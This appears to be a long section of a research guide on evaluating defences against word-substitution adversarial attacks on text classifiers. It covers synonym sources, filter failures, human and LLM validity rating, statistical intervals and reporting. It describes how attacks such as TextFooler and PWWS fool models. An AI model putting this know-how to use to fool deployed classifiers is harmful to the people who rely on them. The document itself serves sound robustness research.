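People labelled the texts with counter-fitted words almost as accurately as the unaltered reviews, but did little better than chance on those altered by BAE and CLARE. This strongly supports the objection to held-out tests. If a defender trains on counter-fitted neighbours and then tests with BERT's words, the test texts are often ones that people can't label, unlike the training texts. Some of the extra failures would therefore occur even with a classifier that matched human judgement perfectly.

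Less valid replacement words might also explain why FreeLB++, which has no word list, gained much less against BERT-Attack on AG News. The objection is weaker against the experiment in which Li, Xu and colleagues removed the attacker's synonyms from each defence, because both versions of the defence faced the same attack.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between how much of a text the attack changed and whether people gave it the right label, although larger changes lowered the meaning ratings. So a formula that multiplies the risk for every replaced word may be better for estimating changes in meaning than changes in label. Their results cover only sentiment and texts of up to 50 words, and replacing words might obscure a news topic less easily than an opinion. They also sampled evenly across small and large changes, whereas a real attack may produce mostly one or the other.

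### What the word sources supply

Chiang and Lee checked whether the candidate words were the cause of invalid texts. For WordNet, they examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in 4,140 successful attacks on AG News. They used an automatic tool to identify the sense of each original word. Only 20.2 per cent of the replacements were synonyms in that sense, while 75.4 per cent were synonyms in some other sense. For example, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos". Another 3.8 per cent were different forms of the original word, such as a verb in another tense, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical.

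For the other sources, they took 30 candidates for every word that TextFooler replaced in its attacks on AG News and compared these candidates with WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
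| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Measured against WordNet, which Chiang and Lee use as the reference, fewer than one candidate in a hundred is a true synonym. That standard is probably too harsh, because the last column may contain acceptable words that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate it. Raters in the study by Hauser and colleagues accepted 24 per cent of TextFooler's replacements in context. Those replacements had already passed the attack's filters, so the two figures measure different things, but the gap is large.

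Using WordNet to decide which texts count as valid would also bias a comparison between word sources towards attacks, and perhaps defences, built on WordNet. Every unfiltered WordNet candidate would pass, because it is by construction a synonym in at least one sense, while a good suggestion from BERT would fail if WordNet omitted it.

More recent attacks still produce obvious mistakes. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* contrasts its attack with older ones that replaced "melodrama" with "shame" and "mr" with "love". The new attack replaced "melodrama" with "melodramadic", which keeps the meaning but isn't a word.

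### What automatic filters miss

If the candidates are poor, the filters have to remove the bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested how well counter-fitted cosine similarity separates true synonyms from other kinds of replacement. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and, in their comparison, 0.5 for guessing. The filter scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, which is worse than guessing, because a form such as "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than most true synonyms are.

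Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were much more likely to accept replacements with higher cosine similarity. The two results are compatible because the sample used by Hauser and colleagues included many unrelated words from BERT, which are easy to detect using similarity, whereas Chiang and Lee tested whether similarity could distinguish one sense of a word from another.

Sentence encoders were no better at telling valid replacements from invalid ones. Replacing words with antonyms lowered sentence similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when up to ten common words were swapped in at random, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, not far below the 0.85 that many attacks require.

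Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then detected only 0.97 errors per item. Morris and colleagues report no grammatical errors for their strict attack, but this means only that LanguageTool detected none. Chiang and Lee found that the strict attack often just changed the form of a verb, which passes both the similarity filter and the grammar check.

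### A rating procedure

People are therefore the best available judges, provided that the evaluator asks them the right questions. The following procedure treats every word source alike:

1. **Draw the sample.** Take the same number of successful attacks for each word source, separately for the undefended and the defended model. Remove the names of the attack and model, and shuffle the altered texts with unaltered ones.
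2. **Ask for the label.** Show each text alone and ask which label it deserves, allowing "unclear" as an answer. Raters who see the original first may simply copy its label.
3. **Ask about meaning.** Show a different group of raters the original and altered passages together, with the changes highlighted, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning.
4. **Check the raters.** Include some questions with obvious answers.
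5. **Apply one rule.** Decide before seeing the results what counts as acceptance, such as a majority for the original label and an average meaning rating of at least "agree". Use the same rule for every source.

The wording of a question about meaning can affect how people rate the texts. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. Hauser and colleagues make the same point about long documents, where raters may not look for the few altered words. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) included pairs of identical texts to provide a baseline for the other similarity ratings.

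Other studies have used parts of this design. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), raters saw the original text only when judging similarity, and they also judged 50 unaltered sentences as a baseline. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had separate groups of people rate sentiment and naturalness, so that an awkward phrase in one question could not influence answers to the other.

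Control questions are worth the effort. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The final version included a note about this and test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) required workers to score at least 80 per cent on a ten-question quiz, then hid one control question on every page.

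### Recomputing the gain

For each model and attack, let $c$ be the accuracy on unaltered texts, $s$ the share of all tested texts on which the attack succeeds, and $v$ the share of rated successes that people accept. Accuracy under attack, counting only accepted texts as failures, is

$$A_{\text{valid}} = c - vs$$

The evaluator calculates this for both models and subtracts the undefended model's result from the defended model's. In the invented example below, both models are equally accurate on unaltered texts. The figures are counts per 100 tested texts.

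| Attack | Undefended: successes, accepted | Defended: successes, accepted | Gain, all successes | Gain, accepted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 70, of which 42 | 30, of which 18 | 40 points | 24 points |
| Held-out | 70, of which 21 | 50, of which 9 | 20 points | 12 points |

When all texts are counted, the defence prevents 57 per cent of the damage from the matched attack and 29 per cent from the held-out one. When only texts rated valid are counted, it prevents 57 per cent in both cases. The apparent dependence on shared words therefore came from invalid texts. The gains in points still differ because, without the defence, valid texts from the held-out attack do less damage.

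The example also shows why people should rate the attack's successes against each model separately. They accept 30 per cent of the held-out attack's successes against the undefended model but only 18 per cent against the defended one. If the defence handles ordinary synonyms well, the attacks that still succeed will rely more on strange words.

The recomputed accuracy is an upper bound because an attack stops as soon as it changes the label. If people reject the resulting text, a valid replacement further down the list might also have changed the label. The evaluator can partly correct for this by letting the attack continue after a rejection, or by asking people to approve candidate words in context before the search begins.

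Passing every attack through one similarity filter would be much less work, but if the defence trained on words from the same vectors the filter uses, the attacks and the defence would again share a synonym source, as they did in the augmentation experiment of Hauser and colleagues.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can rate far more texts than people can. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such models to evaluate and improve adversarial examples. *LBA* (2026), which introduces an attack that uses only labels, used GPT-4o to check whether altered texts kept their meaning and also asked people to classify them.

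A language model can agree with human raters about as well as they agree with each other. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a Gemini model with two people on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. Human judgements of meaning are noisy too, so it's better not to rely on a single rater, whether human or model.

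A language-model judge can score well overall and still make mostly one kind of error. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two such judges on 529 pairs of original and edited reviews that people had already labelled. The edits were meant to change the opinion of the food or the service, so the task differs from checking synonyms. Under the study's acceptance rule, both judges rejected 84 per cent of the failed edits, and 94 per cent of the accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83 per cent of all pairs. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, partly for awkward wording or other changes in meaning that the human labels did not cover. When the researchers planted errors, reversed opinions passed both judges at most 10 per cent of the time, while small changes of fact passed between 52 and 88 per cent of the time.

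A judge that rejects half of the valid texts would distort a comparison of word sources mainly if its rejection rate differed between sources. BERT's suggestions tend to be fluent and WordNet's are often awkward, so a judge that penalises awkward wording could discard more valid texts from WordNet. The evaluator should therefore have people rate a sample from each source and compare the judge's error rates.

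The judge should also not be the model that supplied the replacement words. It works better when applied after the search than during it, because an attack that must satisfy a judge at every step tends to find replacements that the judge wrongly accepts, as the strict version of TextFooler did with verb forms that LanguageTool did not flag.

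## Judging the size of the difference and reporting it

Even when people accept the replacement words, a defence may by chance gain more under the matched attack than under a held-out one, because the evaluator tests a limited sample of texts and often trains each model only once. One example is the plain augmentation baseline that Formento and colleagues compared with SemRoDe. It adds TextFooler examples equal to a tenth of the training set and has no alignment step.

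### One run on 500 texts

They trained each model once and attacked it on 500 texts. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews under attack, in per cent, and the gains in percentage points.

| Attack | Undefended | Augmented | Gain | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (matched) | 12.0 | 21.4 | 9.4 | 4.8 to 14.0 |
| PWWS | 24.0 | 30.4 | 6.4 | 0.9 to 11.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 33.2 | 36.0 | 2.8 | −3.1 to 8.7 |
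| TextBugger | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 to 7.2 |

A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If the two models' results are independent, with accuracies $p_U$ and $p_D$ on $n$ texts each, the interval for the gain is

$$(p_D - p_U) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_U(1-p_U)}{n} + \frac{p_D(1-p_D)}{n}}$$

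For TextFooler this gives 9.4 ± 4.6 points, so the matched gain is larger than the noise from sampling texts. The three unmatched gains average 4.4 points, 5.0 less than the matched gain. If all the results are independent, the interval for that difference is 5.0 ± 5.4, which just includes zero.

Testing on more texts would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle the question, because all the figures come from one undefended model and one augmented model. When Si and colleagues retrained an undefended BERT with a new seed and reran the attacks, its accuracy under attack changed by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Shifts of that size in several of the eight accuracies could explain much of a 5-point difference.

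Formento and colleagues also report the baseline for BERT and for two other datasets. The next table shows the baseline's gains, calculated from their accuracies and success rates.

| Dataset and model | Matched gain | Average unmatched gain | Difference | Gain under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 9.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| AG News, BERT | 21.2 | 7.7 | 13.5 | 10.2 |
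| AG News, RoBERTa | 18.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| SST-2, BERT | 7.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 15.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 10.8 |

The matched gain is larger in five of the six rows, by 6.7 points on average. The two rows for each dataset are not independent, because they share training and test texts. Averaging each pair leaves three differences, 2.0, 11.6 and 6.6 points, and gives an interval of 6.7 ± 11.9. Treating all six rows as independent would narrow it to 6.7 ± 5.4. An advantage for the matched attack is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

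Shared words may not be the main reason for the difference. PWWS has the largest unmatched gain in every row, although its source, WordNet, overlaps least with the counter-fitted replacements. That order might look less odd if overlap were measured by coverage instead of the Jaccard index. For RoBERTa on AG News, augmentation prevented 29 per cent of the damage from each of PWWS and TextFooler. As they stand, these results don't support a simple rule that more overlap means more gain.

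### A difference too large to be noise

The case for a vocabulary effect is stronger in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, where Yoo and Qi trained two versions of A2T. One took its replacements from counter-fitted vectors and the other, A2T-MLM, took them from BERT. They then used both versions as attacks, with the same search and filters, as in the two-source design described earlier. They trained each model with three seeds and attacked 1,000 texts. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for BERT on IMDB.

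| Training | Attack with counter-fitted words | Attack with BERT's words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9 | 76.6 |
| With counter-fitted words | 12.7 | 61.7 |
| With BERT's words | 34.5 | 48.3 |

The matched model does 21.8 points better than the other defended model against the counter-fitted attack and 13.4 points better against the BERT attack. The match bonus is the average of the two, 17.6 points. The bonus ranges from 7 to 37 points across four datasets and two models, while sampling noise from 1,000 texts is about 3 points either way. The tables don't include the variation between the three seeds, but seed noise would have to be very large to produce a bonus in all eight cases.

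Yoo and Qi emphasise that training on one source also helped against the other. On IMDB, training with counter-fitted words reduced the BERT attack's success about half as much as training with BERT's own words did, but on SNLI it hardly helped. Part of the extra gain from training with BERT's own words may come from learning invalid replacements, which they suspect BERT often produces.

When Li, Xu and colleagues took away the attacker's synonym set, the losses they found also exceeded the noise from their 1,000 texts. The smallest loss, for ASCC under TextBugger, was 7.2 ± 4.3 points. This margin, too, leaves out seed noise.

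### Using the same texts and several seeds

Some texts are hard to attack whichever model classifies them, so a text that survives against one model is more likely to survive against another. A paired analysis accounts for this by comparing the models text by text. Under TextFooler, 60 of the 500 film reviews survived against the undefended RoBERTa and 107 against the augmented one. If all 60 were among the 107, the interval for the gain would shrink from ±4.6 points to ±2.6. Formento and colleagues don't give results for individual texts, so a reader can't tell where between these two values the paired interval falls.

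For a single gain, McNemar's test is a simple paired check, which *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) used for sentiment classifiers. It considers only the texts on which one model is right and the other wrong. Comparing two gains takes one more step. Let $D_{i,a}$ be 1 if the defended model still classifies text $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if not, and let $U_{i,a}$ be the same for the undefended model. With a matched attack $m$ and $H$ held-out attacks, calculate for each text

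$$d_i = (D_{i,m} - U_{i,m}) - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(D_{i,h} - U_{i,h})$$

The average of $d_i$ is the matched gain minus the average held-out gain, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Separate intervals for the two gains are a poor substitute for an interval on this difference, because they can overlap even when the difference is clearly above zero.

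The formula gives each text one value because the results of different attacks on the same text are not independent. Four attacks on 500 texts therefore count as 500 values, not 2,000. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases for the same reason. Texts can also come in groups, such as several reviews of one film. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

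To include seed noise, an evaluator can use the Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed for comparing models trained several times. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. Adapted to this problem, it works as follows:

1. Train the undefended and defended models with the same set of seeds, and generate new augmented texts for each seed.
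2. Run every attack on the same test texts against every model, and store a 1 or a 0 for each result.
3. Draw a sample of seeds and a sample of texts, both with replacement. Use the same draws for both models and all the attacks.
4. Calculate the matched gain minus the average held-out gain in this sample.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences is the interval.

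*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) also uses 1,000 draws and applies the same draw of test examples to every method, but it averages over seeds without resampling them. Leaving out one source of noise can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias, with 25 trained models for each. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. Theirs was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the test examples, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

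Three seeds are better than one but still too few for a reliable bootstrap, which can draw only ten distinct samples from them. Fine-tuning results can also vary greatly with the seed. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten RoBERTa models that differed only in their seed averaged 69.7 per cent accuracy on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. Five seeds would be a reasonable minimum, with more needed if the first few give very different results.

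The evaluator should also work out beforehand how many texts the test needs. To detect a true difference $\delta$ four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, Miller's formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\mathrm{Var}(d_i)}{\delta^2}$$

If results in the RoBERTa example are independent, the variance is about 0.38, and detecting a 5-point difference takes roughly 1,200 texts. A test on 500 texts could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Pairing should reduce these numbers, and seed noise increases them.

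An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the gains are equal. A developer who wants to claim that the word source makes no practical difference should choose a margin in advance, say 3 points, and make the claim only if the whole interval lies between −3 and 3.

### Floors, ceilings and ratios

A reliable difference between gains may still be unrelated to the words the attacks use. When an attack is strong enough to defeat almost any model, accuracy is near zero with and without the defence, so the gain has to be small. In an invented example, both models classify every unaltered text correctly, and the defence cuts the odds of a successful attack to a third, whatever words the attack uses.

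| Attack | Success without defence | Success with defence | Gain in points | Share of damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 3.6% | 6.4 | 64% |
| Medium | 60% | 33.3% | 26.7 | 44% |
| Strong | 95% | 86.4% | 8.6 | 9% |

If the medium attack were matched and the strong attack were held out, an evaluator would report an 18-point overstatement that shared vocabulary did not cause. Dividing by the damage doesn't fix this.

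In Yoo and Qi's results on film reviews, training BERT with A2T cut the success rate of A2T's own attack from 20.9 to 13.2 per cent, but TextFooler's fell only from 91.6 to 90.6 per cent. Although both attacks use counter-fitted vectors, A2T's has much stricter filters, and TextFooler fooled nearly every model however it was trained.

Before testing any defence, it is best to adjust the attacks so that each leaves the undefended model with similar accuracy, perhaps 30 to 50 per cent. The number of candidate substitutes and the limit on changed words are convenient settings to adjust. Reporting the gain at two or three attack strengths shows whether the difference depends on the strength chosen. SemRoDe's gain, for example, varied widely with the number of candidates.

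The difference in points should come before any percentage such as "the defence kept half its gain", because the ratio is unstable when the matched gain is small. For augmented RoBERTa on film reviews, the average unmatched gain is 47 per cent of the matched one, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 15 to 108 per cent. For BERT, the unmatched gain is −1.0 and the matched gain is −2.0, which gives a similar ratio of 50 per cent even though the defence had no gain to keep. A ratio is useful only when the matched gain is well above its own noise.

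### Accuracy when any attack may succeed

A real attacker can try several word sources and use whichever works, so the evaluator should count a text as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under every attack in the test. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) calls this attack bundling and warns that separate results for each attack can be badly misleading. For example, if ten attacks each fool the model on a different tenth of the texts, accuracy is 90 per cent under each attack alone but zero under all ten together.

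The combined accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, but it may be much lower. For RoBERTa on film reviews, it is between 0 and 9 per cent with augmentation and between 0 and 5 per cent without a defence. Formento and colleagues' published figures aren't enough to narrow these ranges, because the calculation needs the result of each attack on each text. The validity check matters even more here, because each added attack creates more chances of succeeding with a word that changes the text's correct label. A stricter version of the measure counts a text as a failure only if people accept at least one of the successful alterations as valid.

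### A reporting template

In the following invented report, a developer augmented BERT's training data with counter-fitted neighbours and tested the model on film reviews. The opening table describes the whole experiment.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Sources and settings | Training: counter-fitted vectors. Attacks: the four sources below, with the same ranked greedy search, 50 candidates and filters |
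| Sample | 2,000 texts, five seeds |
| Accuracy on unaltered texts | 90% undefended, 89% defended |
| Matched gain minus average held-out gain | 9 points (95% interval 6 to 12) |
| Worst source | BERT by all successes; the language model by accepted successes |
| Accuracy when any attack may succeed | 14% undefended, 25% defended |

The other table gives the results for each source. Coverage here is weighted by successful attacks on the undefended model. The validity column shows the share of successful attacks that people accept as valid, for both the undefended and defended models.

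| Attack source | Coverage | Accuracy under attack | Gain (95% interval) | Validity | Gain, accepted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted (matched) | 96% | 30 → 52% | 22 (19 to 25) | 40%, 38% | 8.9 |
| WordNet | 31% | 34 → 49% | 15 (12 to 18) | 30%, 29% | 4.2 |
| BERT | 18% | 32 → 43% | 11 (8 to 14) | 20%, 18% | 2.3 |
| Language model | 24% | 33 → 46% | 13 (10 to 16) | 55%, 54% | 7.1 |

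BERT's words leave the defended model with the lowest accuracy when every success counts, but people reject most of them. When only accepted texts count, the language model lowers accuracy the most, to 66 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for BERT's words. The evaluator should choose the worst source again in each bootstrap sample, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to look worse than it really is.

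These results would support the following claim:

> Training with counter-fitted neighbours raised accuracy under attack by 22 points when the attack used the same neighbours, and by 11 to 15 points when the attack used WordNet, BERT or a language model. Testing with the same neighbours overstated the average gain against the other three sources by 9 points. An attacker who could try all four sources still fooled the defended model on most reviews. All the attacks used the same search method, and people judged many of the successful alterations invalid.

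At least half of the gain remained with every other synonym source, so "the gain came from shared words" would not be a fair summary. "Robust to synonym substitution" would not be a fair summary either.

### Reading a paper that reports only matched tests

Checklists have limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that the items in its own list are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. A reader who has only matched results can still learn a good deal by asking these questions:

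1. **How many word sources are there?** TextFooler, the genetic attack and the toolkit's TextBugger together count as one.
2. **Did the attack run against the finished defence?** Scores on stored examples may mostly reflect a change of seed.
3. **Are the undefended results from the same experiment?** Without them, there is no gain to judge.
4. **Is the gain larger than the noise?** With 500 texts, a gain of more than about 6 points exceeds sampling noise whatever the accuracies, and with 1,000 texts more than about 4. A single training run adds noise that these limits leave out.
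5. **Does the defence use a word list?** If it doesn't, shared vocabulary can't explain the gain, though the developers may still have tuned it to the attack.
6. **Did people check the successful texts?** If most are invalid, even a large gain may have little practical value.
7. **Can someone run the missing test?** With the trained model and the attack code, changing the word source may take only a few hours, which is better than deducting a guessed percentage from the published gain.
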